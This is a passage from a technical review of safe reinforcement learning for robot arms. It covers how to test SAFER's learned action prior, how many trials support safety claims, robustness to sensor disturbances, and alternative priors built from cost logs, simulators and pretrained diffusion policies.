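SAFER's decoder alone was not enough to keep the arm safe. Exploring with the prior used the same decoder but had between 2.7 and 371 times as many violations as SAFER. On Task 1, the agent's own motor commands account for about 5,000 of the 50,000 steps. Even if every one of those steps had been a violation, about 1,200 of the 6,203 violations would have come from the decoder's commands, twice SAFER's total. The description of this method mentions no limit on z, so the decoder may have produced commands that SAFER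 rules out. The agent's own commands may also have moved the arm into positions unlike those in the recordings.

Slack and colleagues did not compare SAFER with any method that uses a constraint signal during training, because their setting requires the robot to learn its safety constraints entirely from labelled recordings. This is consistent with the setting, but the simulator detects every contact, so they could have run such a method as a reference to show how much safety the robot loses by learning without the signal. They also left out two other methods that use action priors because earlier work had found them worse than PARROT, but that work had compared task performance, not safety.

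### Counting violations by step and by episode

The total number of safety violations during training does not show how many episodes included one. If each episode lasted 25 steps, as in PARROT's recordings, 50,000 steps would contain 2,000 episodes. SAFER's 1,707 violations on Task 5 could then come from as few as 69 episodes (3%) with constant contact or as many as 1,707 (85%) with one brief touch each. A test report should give the share of steps and the share of episodes with violations, along with the force of the contacts if the robot can measure it.

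Episodes that end early can make a robot look safer than it is. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that total violations per episode can fall while violations per step rise, because the robot crashes sooner. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by counting an episode as a failure if the robot exceeds its safety budget or does not complete the task, so a robot that does nothing also fails.

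But the combined count can hide what went wrong. One of their simulated cars exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. When they added noise to its sensors, this fell to 14.6%, but the share of episodes in which it failed the task rose from zero to 70%. The car seemed safer because it often failed the task. Reporting unsafe and unsuccessful episodes separately, next to the combined figure, shows this.

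Testers also need to measure violations during training separately from violations in use. The task policy changes constantly during training, so the training total mixes the behaviour of many policies. To make a claim about the finished robot, testers should freeze the task policy and run new episodes. In those episodes, they should choose abstract actions the same way the robot will in use, because sampling z can give a different violation rate from taking its most likely value.

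In SAFER's setting, the new task has no violation signal, so engineers also need to add a way to detect violations during a safety test, such as a contact sensor or a person watching recordings. If they install a sensor, they can also use it to stop the arm during training.

### How many clean trials support a claim

If the true chance of a violation in an episode is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible after n clean episodes, at 95% confidence:

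p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Clean episodes, no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*ROBOGATE* (2026) sets pass marks for grasping robots, including a success rate of at least 92%, drops in at most 3% of trials and no collisions. How much safety a collision-free result demonstrates depends on the number of trials. A robot that completes 50 trials without a collision could still collide once in every 17 attempts. Trials alone become impractical for showing that failures are very rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

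A few failures don't rule out a safety claim, but the tester then needs more episodes to support it. GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes a tester needs to show, with 90% confidence, that at most 5% of episodes fail. The tester needs 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail.

These numbers apply when the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance. Suppose instead that a tester starts with 45 episodes, extends the test to 77 if there is a failure, and to 105 if there is more than one. A robot that fails in 5% of episodes would then pass about 18% of such tests instead of the intended 10%.

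The formula also assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. If someone places the box in the same spot for 50 grasps, the results may provide little more information than a single grasp. Changing the box's position, the lighting and the order of objects between trials makes the results less correlated.

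Comparing two robots takes more trials than checking one. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per robot, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% one would take about 2,300 trials per robot. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten episodes per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about ±30 percentage points. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about single tasks.

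A continuous score can reduce the number of trials needed for a comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, cites a case in which 18 trials with a continuous score were enough to establish a difference that would have needed 80 with a pass-or-fail score. In a safety test, the score could be the smallest distance between the arm and the box. It would distinguish a robot that completes 50 trials with 2 cm to spare from one that completes them with 2 mm to spare, even though neither touches the box.

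*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to obtain valid confidence intervals for a policy's real-world performance.

### Tests for a robot that keeps learning

A safety test result applies only to the version of the task policy that was tested. If the robot updates the policy afterwards, the new version needs its own test. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will eventually pass by luck.

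Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a test that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a bet. To rule out an average cost of m per trial, on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester starts with a capital of 1. After each trial with cost Y, the tester multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is a stake chosen before the trial. If the true average cost is m or higher, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When it does reach 20, the tester can rule out m with 95% confidence and stop.

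With m = 0.05 and a fixed stake of 0.5, each clean trial (Y = 0) multiplies the capital by 1.025, and each violation (Y = 1) multiplies it by 0.525. Without violations, the capital reaches 20 after 122 trials, and one violation adds 26 to the number of clean trials needed. With the largest permitted stake, 59 clean trials would be enough, the same as in a test of fixed size, but a single violation would reduce the capital to zero. Tangri and Calliess adjust the stake as results come in.

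Dejavu can test a new policy before that policy controls the robot. It uses recordings of the current policy, which must already be safe, and weights them by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 25 recorded actions, the weight is 1.1²⁵, or about 11. Weights grow quickly when the policies differ, so the new policy has to stay close to the current one. Dejavu also caps the weights, and when a weight exceeds the cap, the estimated cost can be too low.

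To cover a series of updates, the tester divides one error allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These fractions never add up to more than 1, no matter how many tests follow, so the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy stays within the allowance. Approval is based on average discounted cost, so an approved policy can still have high-cost episodes.

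For SAFER, the weights would be easy to compute because successive task policies share the same decoder, so only their probabilities for z need comparing. But the recordings from the new task would need violation labels, and the first task policy would have to pass a direct test.

### New objects and changed dynamics

Trials should be counted in the unit the claim is about. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the robot tried, not on how many attempts it made. Suppose an arm grasps ten new objects 30 times each without touching the box. Those 300 attempts are strong evidence about the ten objects, but the upper bound on the share of new objects that would lead to contact is still 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 objects, all without contact.

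By the same reasoning, even if the arm had never touched the box in any of SAFER's six tasks, up to 39% of similar tasks could still cause violations. Slack and colleagues also chose the six from the more complex tasks, not at random. Their description doesn't make clear whether the recordings used to train the prior included these tasks. If so, the results show less about how SAFER handles new tasks.

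Each complete training run counts as one sample when testing claims about the training process. Runs can differ widely. PARROT's violation count on Task 1 had a standard deviation of 3,026 across runs. Even if five training runs had no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a violation in the next run would be 45%.

GS and colleagues also tested how policies cope with changed physics. They varied the mass and friction of one simulated car, which had been trained with a safety constraint, by 25% in either direction. Across these changes, 2.7% to 3.5% of episodes exceeded the safety budget. Delays between a command and its execution were more serious, and the car did not pass their reliability test with those delays. They trained only one policy for each combination of algorithm and environment, so their 10,000 episodes per condition measure those policies precisely but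 give little evidence about the algorithms in general.

A pass or fail result can be misleading when the measurement is close to the limit. Without noise, the same car failed the reliability test because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, and the limit was 5%. With a little noise added to its motors, the bound was 4.9% and it passed. The noise is unlikely to have made the car more reliable, and reporting the bounds shows how close the two results were.

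Motor noise can matter more for other robots. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated running robot fell 164 times on average without noise in its commands and 388 times with the stronger of two noise levels. The standard deviations were 211 and 329 across ten runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The robot also trained with the noise each time, which is easier than first encountering it in use.

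Training can prepare a robot for such changes. *SPiDR* (2025) trains policies in simulation and, according to Tangri and Calliess, penalises situations in which simulators with different physical settings disagree. These policies met their safety constraints on two real robots without further training there. But Tangri and Calliess point out that *SPiDR*'s guarantee covers the range of physical settings assumed in training and does not certify an individual policy on a particular robot, so the policy still needs to be tested on that robot.

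### Disturbed observations

Small errors in what a robot observes can make it much less safe. In an early systematic study, *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots under safety constraints, then slightly altered their observations in three ways. Across six tasks, the average safety cost per episode was between 0 and 4.6 with unaltered observations and between 29 and 184 with the most harmful kind of alteration.

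They attribute this to safe policies often operating at the edge of what the constraint allows. If unsafe behaviour earns more reward, the best policy within the constraint incurs as much safety cost as is allowed, so any error can push it over the limit. In one driving task, the disturbance increased both the safety cost and the reward, so an engineer watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

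In recent tests, GS and colleagues added random noise, at 5% of each sensor's range, to the observations of a simulated robot trained with a safety constraint. The robot exceeded its safety budget in 11.2% of episodes, up from 2.1% without the noise, and failed its task in 31%, up from 0.8%. Noise of the same relative size in its motor commands made almost no difference.

A policy that passes a safety test with random noise may still fail often under worst-case disturbances. Fan and colleagues compared random disturbances with deliberately harmful ones of the same size, in simulation and on a small real robot driving around an indoor track. The robot usually drove safely under the random disturbances but left the track in most runs under the harmful ones.

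In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study disturbances that build up from step to step, and argue that defences designed for separate, single-step errors fail against them. A slipping camera mount could have a similar effect on a real robot. SAFER's window of 16 past images might not reveal the slip, because all the images would be shifted by nearly the same amount.

Training a policy with disturbed observations can make it safer, but it can also lower the reward. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one form of this training kept the average cost below 7 on all six tasks, even with the most harmful disturbances, but cut the reward on one task from 707 to 358. Training with random noise gave no protection in the driving task mentioned above. Fan and colleagues later found that training against harmful disturbances protected robots inconsistently when the disturbances came from a different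 method than the one used in training. Penalising a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its input worked better in their tests, though it could also reduce performance. Policies that had learned to drive more slowly were also safer, because they kept a margin.

None of these experiments used a learned action prior. In SAFER, a disturbed image affects the task policy, the encoder and the decoder at once, and the limit on z doesn't protect against a decoder that uses the wrong flow. Small errors also matter in images of 48 by 48 pixels. If the camera's view is 48 cm wide, one pixel covers 1 cm, which may be more than the gap between the gripper and the wall.

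To test SAFER, testers could shift the camera image by one or two pixels, dim the lights, delay the images, repeat a single frame to mimic a frozen camera, and let the calibration drift slowly over an episode. They can do much of this without moving the arm, by feeding altered recordings to the networks and measuring how much the motor command changes for the same z.

### Signs of a misread context

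An encoder can learn to identify a task by recognising the policy that collected the data, a known shortcut described in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). SAFER's encoder might learn to recognise how the scripted arm approached narrow boxes instead of the boxes themselves. The task policy moves differently, so this cue would fail when the robot starts learning.

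Engineers can look for these signs in the logs:

- The context jumps from one step to the next although the scene has barely changed.
- The context changes when the arm moves differently in front of the same box.
- The contexts on the new task lie far from all those in the recordings.
- The encoder's variance is high. The run-time loop ignores the variance, but the program can still record it.
- Violations cluster in the first 16 steps, when zeros fill part of the window, or after the gripper has blocked the view for a long time.
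- The same z gives very different commands for nearly identical images.

Engineers also use held-out recordings of safe actions to check how much the decoder relies on the context. They replace each context with one from a different kind of box and measure how much the likelihood of the recorded action falls. If the likelihood hardly changes, the decoder is ignoring the context, but if it falls sharply, the decoder relies on the context and an encoder error could be dangerous.

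### Signs that the limit is too tight

When a limit is too tight, the first sign is that both violations and successes stay low throughout training. This could also mean that the task needs more training, so engineers need other evidence.

The abstract actions provide some evidence of whether the limit η is too tight or too loose. If most of them have components close to −η or η, the task policy is probably trying to reach commands that the limit excludes. If successes also stay rare, a tight limit is a likely cause. If successes and violations both rise, the limit is more likely too loose, and the policy may have found rewarding but unsafe commands near the edge of the allowed range.

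Engineers can also check the limit against successful recordings from older tasks by converting each command to its abstract action and counting the attempts that stay within the limit from start to finish. If a limit keeps 95% of safe commands and the excluded ones occur at random, only 28% of 25-step attempts would stay within it throughout. A low share does not prove that the task is impossible, because the robot does not have to copy any recorded attempt exactly. It is more worrying if the excluded commands all belong to the same part of the task, such as closing the gripper or lifting.

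The most direct way to test whether a limit is too tight is to loosen it slightly in a simulator and train again. If success rises quickly and violations barely change, the original limit was too tight.

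## Building the prior from costs, simulators or pretrained robot policies

SAFER needs recordings of related tasks with the unsafe steps marked. Engineers who lack such recordings may have logs with a cost for every step, a rough simulator, or a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations. Any of these can supply a decoder for a task policy to steer, but each covers different dangers.

### Logged data with costs

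Logs with costs suit robots whose mistakes take time to cause harm, which SAFER's contact labels miss. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Koirala and colleagues, instead judges each recorded command by the costs that follow it. Their method, LSPC, first learns two estimates from the logs. Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost after taking command a in state s, and V_c(s) is the usual cost from that state onwards. A conditional variational autoencoder then learns to reproduce the recorded commands, with its loss for each one multiplied by

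w(s, a) = exp(λ[V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)]).

λ sets how strongly cost affects the weight, and the experiments mostly used λ = 2. Suppose that V_c is 0.5 in some state, and that the expected future cost is 0.1 for a careful move and 1 for a swing towards the wall. The careful move gets a weight of 2.2 and the swing 0.37, so the careful move counts six times as much. If the recorded commands in that state are split evenly between the two, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly still gives the swing a 14% probability.

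All the weights are positive, so LSPC's objective has no unbounded term like the one in SAFER's. But the weights only compare commands within one state. If every recorded command near a wall leads to contact, V_c and Q_c are equal there, each command gets a weight of 1, and the decoder learns to hit the wall. For some tasks, mainly the driving ones, Koirala and colleagues also gave commands zero weight when the cost value exceeded 0.02, which removed them from training.

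A second network then serves as the task policy. It takes the state as input and outputs an abstract action z with 32 components, and a tanh function keeps each component between −ε and ε. The decoder stays fixed while this network learns to reproduce the recorded commands that earned more reward than usual. The robot never explores, but the logs have to come from the task itself because the network learns from their recorded rewards. Engineers could reuse the decoder on a new task by training another task policy through trial and error, as SAFER does, but Koirala and colleagues tested only learning from logs.

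Their limits are so tight that, with ε = 0.25, a random 32-component Gaussian draw has about a 3 in 10²³ chance of falling inside them. The random version of LSPC draws z from inside the limit without regard to reward, which shows how safe the decoder is before any optimisation through it.

On 28 simulated tasks, Koirala and colleagues compared both versions with FISOR, a diffusion-based method that treats safety as a hard constraint. Rewards in the table are normalized using the lowest and highest returns for each task, and a cost below 1 is within budget.

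| Tasks | Reward-seeking LSPC (reward / cost) | Random LSPC (reward / cost) | FISOR (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (9 tasks) | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.08 |
| Safety Gymnasium (11 tasks) | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.39 / 0.03 |

The reward-seeking version earned more reward than FISOR in all three groups and stayed within budget on every task, but it incurred between two and seven times as much cost as FISOR. With a budget of ten collisions per episode, the driving averages would correspond to about three collisions for LSPC and fewer than one for FISOR. LSPC is the better choice if the budget reflects what the robot can tolerate, and FISOR is better if every collision matters. The Bullet result also depends on a looser limit, because Koirala and colleagues raised ε from 0.25 to 0.6 on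 all but one of those tasks. They did this to improve the reward, since the costs there were low enough to allow it.

The constrained decision transformer earned more reward than LSPC, at 0.55 in Safety Gymnasium and 0.68 in Bullet, but it exceeded the budget on eight of those 19 tasks.

Two further experiments show how reward-seeking can lead to unsafe behavior despite a safe prior. When Koirala and colleagues lowered λ to 1, the random version earned more reward on one task and stayed safe. The reward-seeking version, built on the same kind of decoder, also earned more, but its costs rose and could exceed the budget. The researchers suggest that the second network exploits errors in the decoder by choosing values of z that decode to rewarding but unsafe commands.

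The other experiment swapped the roles, training the decoder for reward and the second network for low cost. With a tight limit, the second network could hardly reduce the cost, because the decoder offered few safe commands to choose from. A looser limit lowered both the cost and the reward. This supports putting safety into the decoder, where the later search for reward is less likely to remove it.

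### What LSPC's violation bound guarantees

Koirala and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget κ:

V_c − κ ≤ [2C / (1 − γ)²] · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)).

C is the largest cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor. The divergences ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far the safe decoder's policy is from the trained policy and from the best possible policy.

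For C = 1, γ = 0.99 and divergences of 0.01, the first factor is 20,000 and the second is 0.141, so the bound is about 2,800. But a robot that incurs the maximum cost at every step forever has a total discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound permits any behaviour. Both divergences would have to be about 0.00001 to reduce the bound to 100, and about 0.000000001 to reduce it to a single violation. Nobody can check the second divergence, because the best policy is unknown.

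According to a further theorem, the excess cost shrinks towards zero as the logs grow, but the proof contains an error. It shows that an estimation error, multiplied by the square root of the number of samples, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and then relies on the same quantity approaching zero. Both can be true only if the variance is zero. More data probably does help, but the proof does not establish how much, so the evidence for LSPC comes from its experiments.

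### A rough simulator

Without recordings, a robot can practise in a simulator. Usually, the robot learns the whole task there and the result is transferred, which requires an accurate model of every object involved. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses the simulator only to learn the decoder. Its simulated scenes took less than 20 minutes each to build and contained a whiteboard or a table, but no pen marks to wipe off and no task reward. Such a scene is enough to learn which surfaces the robot can reach and what it can bump into.

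Their robot has two arms, a moving base and a movable camera, with 17 motor controls in total. SLAC replaces these with an abstract action made of a few components, each with four possible values. In training, the simulator picks the values at random and the decoder runs for 50 steps. The objective rewards the decoder when each component controls one feature of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera:

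Σᵢ [I(Sᵢ; zᵢ) − 0.1 · I(S₋ᵢ; zᵢ)].

I is mutual information, which measures how well one quantity predicts another. Sᵢ is the feature assigned to component zᵢ, and S₋ᵢ is all the other features. A separate network predicts zᵢ from Sᵢ, and the decoder receives a higher reward when the prediction is correct. The second term discourages side effects, such as moving the arms when turning the camera.

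Nothing in this objective discourages damage, so Hu and colleagues add a safety reward with four penalties:

−0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 · [collision] − 0.05 · [excessive force].

The first two penalise large commands and sudden changes from the previous command, a_prev. Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

These penalties compete with the reward for distinct behaviour. With no information, the guessing network gives the correct one of four values a probability of 0.25, so the reward is log 0.25 = −1.39 per step. A perfect guess gives a reward of 0, so making one component fully recognisable can add up to 1.39 per step, about seven times the collision penalty. If bumping into the table made two behaviours easier to tell apart, training could reinforce the collision. SLAC also has no equivalent of SAFER's limit η, so the task policy may choose any combination of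 values.

After 10 million steps in simulation, Hu and colleagues froze the decoder and trained a task policy on the real robot for 50 minutes per task. The robot received ten motor commands per second, and each abstract action covered 50 commands, so the task policy made only about 600 decisions in that time. The table shows successes in ten test runs, followed by the number of safety violations during real-world training.

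| Method | Wipe board | Wipe board past obstacle | Push rubbish into tray | Sweep rubbish into bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 9/10; 1 | 8/10; 4 | 9/10; 0 | 7/10; 0 |
| Real-world learning from scratch | 0/10; 8 | 0/10; 22 | 0/10; 6 | 0/10; 9 |
| Simulation, then real-world learning | 4/10; 34 | 2/10; 37 | 3/10; 26 | 0/10; 33 |
| Simulation only | 2/10; none counted | 2/10; none counted | 4/10; none counted | 0/10; none counted |

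SLAC had five violations across the four tasks, compared with 45 for learning from scratch and 130 for continuing from a policy trained in simulation. Both methods that trained the whole task in simulation had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues had to build the task's objects and reward into the simulator for them. The differences are large enough to be convincing despite the small number of tests.

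Four of SLAC's five violations happened on the task with an obstacle between the robot and the board. The simulation did not include this obstacle, so the decoder could not learn to avoid it. The task policy had to learn to avoid it on the real robot, where the reward penalised collisions and large forces. SAFER's task policy gets no such penalty, so SLAC's low violation counts are not evidence that its decoder would be safe without one.

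A rough simulator therefore suits hazards that are easy to model, such as walls, furniture and the robot's joints. It is less useful when the danger depends on something the simulator gets wrong, such as how hard a gripper can squeeze an egg. Hu and colleagues point out that a coarse set of abstract actions speeds up learning but may rule out the precise movements some tasks need.

### A pretrained diffusion or flow policy

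Many laboratories already have a diffusion or flow policy trained on demonstrations, and this is the quickest source of a decoder. DSRL, a method from Wagenmaker and colleagues, steers such a policy by choosing its starting noise. This avoids fine-tuning the diffusion policy itself, which would require passing gradients back through every denoising step and would be slow and numerically unstable. Like SAFER, DSRL limits each component of the noise.

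Large pretrained policies are also slow to run. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generalist policy π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to produce an action on an ordinary graphics card, and that some other models take over 300. An arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 2 to 6 cm in that time. If the robot computes the next movement while it executes the previous one, the task policy chooses noise for a scene that will have changed by the time the new movement starts.

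Zhu and colleagues give the task policy the commands that are already queued, so it can predict where the arm will be. They also have it choose the starting noise later. π0 uses about two thirds of its computing time to interpret the images and instructions and needs the noise only after that, so the task policy can use a newer image, which may show an obstacle that has just moved. π0 still works from the older image, so the task policy can avoid the obstacle only if some choice of noise makes π0 produce a suitable movement.

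The relation between noise and movement is also irregular. *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that similar noise vectors can produce different commands, and that different vectors can produce the same command. A small change in z may therefore cause a large change in movement, which matters for safety. The method learns a shared representation of commands and noise, so one estimate of return serves both. It performed up to two or three times as well as other methods on some tasks, but it includes no safety constraint. The same idea could apply to cost, because with a deterministic decoder, each noise vector has exactly the same expected future cost as the command it produces.

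### Why safe demonstrations are not enough

A policy that imitates careful people can still be unsafe. In *PACT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four policies trained on demonstrations, from a small diffusion policy to the generalist π0.5, on seven simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They counted an attempt as safe only if it met every physical requirement, such as not poking an object with the gripper. On average, the policies were safe in 32% to 41% of attempts.

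A policy trained only on safe demonstrations can still act unsafely. In *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 150 recordings of an arm moving a bottle past another bottle. The motion planner that produced the recordings treated the obstacle as 4 cm wider than it was, and the researchers kept only recordings that passed a safety check. The resulting policy was still unsafe at 22% of steps. Small copying errors can add up until the arm reaches positions that no recording covers, where the policy's commands are unreliable.

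Demonstrations also contain no information about hazards that appear later. When Chen and colleagues placed a new obstacle in the path of a real robot doing a lifting task, the robot hit it under the unsteered policy. A task policy that chooses the noise to maximise reward may also favour unsafe movements that random noise would seldom produce.

### Keeping the noise close to the prior

A hard limit on z allows the task policy to settle at the edge. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, instead penalise distance from ordinary noise. Their task policy adds a shift Δ to a fresh Gaussian sample g:

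z = g + Δ(s, g), with the average of ‖Δ‖² at most δ.

Training raises the penalty on further shifts when the average squared shift exceeds δ and lowers it when the average is below δ. Most experiments used δ = 0.35.

In a simulated running task, DSRL's noise grew steadily longer and its performance fell, while the noise from their method stayed close to the Gaussian. However, both methods ran with a limit of 100 on the length of z, which is much too loose. The highest limit that generally worked for Wagenmaker and colleagues was 3 per component, which keeps the length below 32 even when z has 112 components. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about DSRL with a sensible limit.

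Simsir and Oguz also tested the method on a real arm, after training the shift in a matching simulation. The arm picked up and placed a cube in 33 of 40 attempts, up from 18, and hung a mug in 17 of 20, up from 11. The improvement with the cube is clear, but the improvement with the mug could partly be luck. In a simulated task with several routes around obstacles, DSRL always took the same route, while a small δ preserved many of them, which is useful if one is blocked.

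None of these experiments measured safety, and the constraint does not ensure it. In the one-dimensional flow near the right wall, f(z) = −2 + 0.5z, the gripper moves towards the wall when z exceeds 4. With δ = 0.35, a policy that shifts z equally in every state can shift it by up to 0.59, which raises the chance of moving towards the wall from 0.003% to 0.03%. But the constraint limits only the average squared shift across states, so a policy could shift z by 4 in the 2% of states closest to the wall and not at all elsewhere. Its average squared shift would be 0.32, within the constraint, and in those states it would move towards the wall half the time.

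### Aligning the policy with physical safety

PACT changes the pretrained policy itself. It requires a cost function c(s, a) for each danger, for example one that grows as the gripper tilts away from the correct angle. From the original policy μ, it defines a safer one:

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(−λc(s, a)).

Suppose the original policy chooses a command with a cost of 1 in 60% of cases and a harmless command with a cost of 0 in the other 40%. With λ = 3, the formula multiplies the weight of the first command by 0.05, which reduces its share to 7%. Increasing λ reduces the share further, but never to zero.

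Sampling directly from this formula would require evaluating the cost function at every step, which needs the exact positions of objects. Wu and colleagues use those positions only in training. As the policy attempts the task, they use the cost function to work out how each planned movement should change to become safer, and they train the network to make that change without the cost function. After training, the robot needs only its usual observations. This training uses neither demonstrations nor task rewards, so it doesn't teach the policy how to do the task.

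That makes large changes risky. When Wu and colleagues applied the full penalty at once, the policy drifted into unfamiliar situations, lost the ability to do the task and could not recover. They therefore increase the penalty in small steps, each starting from the previous step's policy. Because the exponential factors multiply, ten steps with a tenth of the penalty each lead in theory to the same final policy as one step with the full penalty.

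The next table gives averages over the seven simulated tasks, in per cent. DP3 is a diffusion policy that uses 3D point clouds, and RDT-1B is another generalist model.

| Original policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45 | 73 | 41 | 65 |
| DP3 | 27 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| RDT-1B | 56 | 79 | 36 | 62 |
| π0.5 | 56 | 81 | 37 | 62 |

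Safety and success improved together for all four policies. This is not very surprising, because the cost functions describe mistakes that also ruin the task, such as a badly aligned gripper. Wu and colleagues did not test dangerous shortcuts, such as dragging an object up along the wall of the box.

Even after alignment, between 35% and 59% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement. When π0.5 stacked blocks, its success rate rose from 67% to 92%, but its share of safe attempts rose only from 25% to 30%. Wu and colleagues report that safety improved by 36.0% and task progress by 36.8% on four real tasks, including moving an egg and assembling a graphics card.

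In simulation, PACT also did better than reinforcement learning that started from the same diffusion policy. When the robot poured water, 64% of attempts were safe with PACT and 31% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On block stacking, a policy that imitated attempts guided by the cost function was safe more often than PACT (59% of attempts, compared with 48%) but succeeded less often.

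PACT is suited to dangers that an engineer can describe with a smooth formula. The formula penalises only the cost of the planned movement, so, unlike LSPC's estimates, it misses harm that comes later. Wu and colleagues also focus on geometry and movement, and leave contact forces to future work.

An aligned policy could serve as the fixed decoder for DSRL, which would give the task policy a safer starting point. But the decoder would still assign some probability to unsafe commands, so training for reward could lead the task policy back to them. Engineers would need to limit the noise and test the final policy.

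### Learning from a yes-or-no safety check

Sometimes nobody can write a smooth cost function, but software can still check whether a given arm position causes a collision. Ma and colleagues build such a check into a flow policy. The policy starts with a position near the arm's current one and moves it towards the planned position in small updates. Before each update, the software checks points along the straight line to the next position. If it finds a collision, it narrows down where the line leaves the safe region and shortens the update to end just before that point. It would keep at most 40% of a 5 cm update towards a wall 2 cm away.

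The same correction runs during training. The program also checks pairs of nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, and adjusts the learning signal so that the policy learns to move along the boundary instead of pushing against it. This method could not rely on SAFER's labels, because the program has to check positions that are not in any recording.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on the simulated bottle task, with 30 attempts per version. The fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded 13 times and was safe at 78% of steps. With the safety check, it succeeded 11 times and was safe at every step. A version without the adjusted learning signal succeeded eight times. Thirty attempts are too few to rank these success rates. The perfect safety record is more informative because it follows from the method as long as the check is correct.

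That guarantee covers the 20 positions in each planned sequence but not the movement between them. It assumes that the arm reaches those positions accurately and that the scene stays still. The check also used exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. Because the correction only shortens an update, it cannot steer around an obstacle if the policy moves the arm straight toward one.

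The checks also slow planning. One sequence took 1.345 seconds to plan, about 19 times as long as without them. This delay may be acceptable for an arm that places bottles on an otherwise empty table, but not for one that shares the table with a person, whose hand can cross the arm's path in much less than a second.

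## Risk screening, noise search and fallback policies at run time

SAFER's limit is the same in every state and stays fixed during training. Other methods use a prior more flexibly. They penalise the task policy for deviating from the prior, screen the prior's proposed actions for risk, search its noise for a safe movement, or switch to a cautious policy when the danger rises.

### A penalty for straying from the prior

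Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced SPiRL, which learns skills from recordings without reward or safety labels. Its decoder does not receive the state, so the same abstract action z produces the same commands everywhere. A separate network, the skill prior p(z | s), gives a Gaussian distribution over the skills that the recordings contain for situations like s. The task policy then maximises

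E[ Σ r̃(s, z) − α · KL(π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)) ],

where r̃ is the reward collected during one skill and α sets the price of each unit of divergence from the prior. Soft actor-critic already rewards randomness, which amounts to penalising distance from a uniform distribution. SPiRL puts the learned prior in place of the uniform one.

The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form, which *VLAW* (2026) gives for robot policies:

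π*(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · exp(A(s, z) / α).

The advantage A(s, z) is how much more return z yields than the prior's average choice. PACT uses the same formula with a cost in place of the reward.

Suppose the prior for the box tasks assigns 99% probability to careful lifts and 1% to lifts that drag the object up along the wall. As in the earlier example, dragging earns 8 points more than a careful lift. With α = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of dragging by e⁸, or about 2,980, and the robot drags the object 97% of the time. With α = 5, it drags the object 5% of the time. But multiplying all rewards by five would bring that figure back to 97%, so no fixed α is safe for every reward.

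Pertsch and colleagues therefore set a target for the divergence and adjust α during training, raising it when the divergence exceeds the target. They used a target of 1 for a maze and 5 for two robot manipulation tasks. Both targets still let the policy often choose skills that are rare under the prior. A policy that always picks from a group of skills with prior probability p has a divergence of at least log(1/p), which is 4.6 for p = 1%. If the skills that drag the object have a prior probability of 1%, the arm could drag it every time with a target of 5, and in about 36% of cases with a target of 1.

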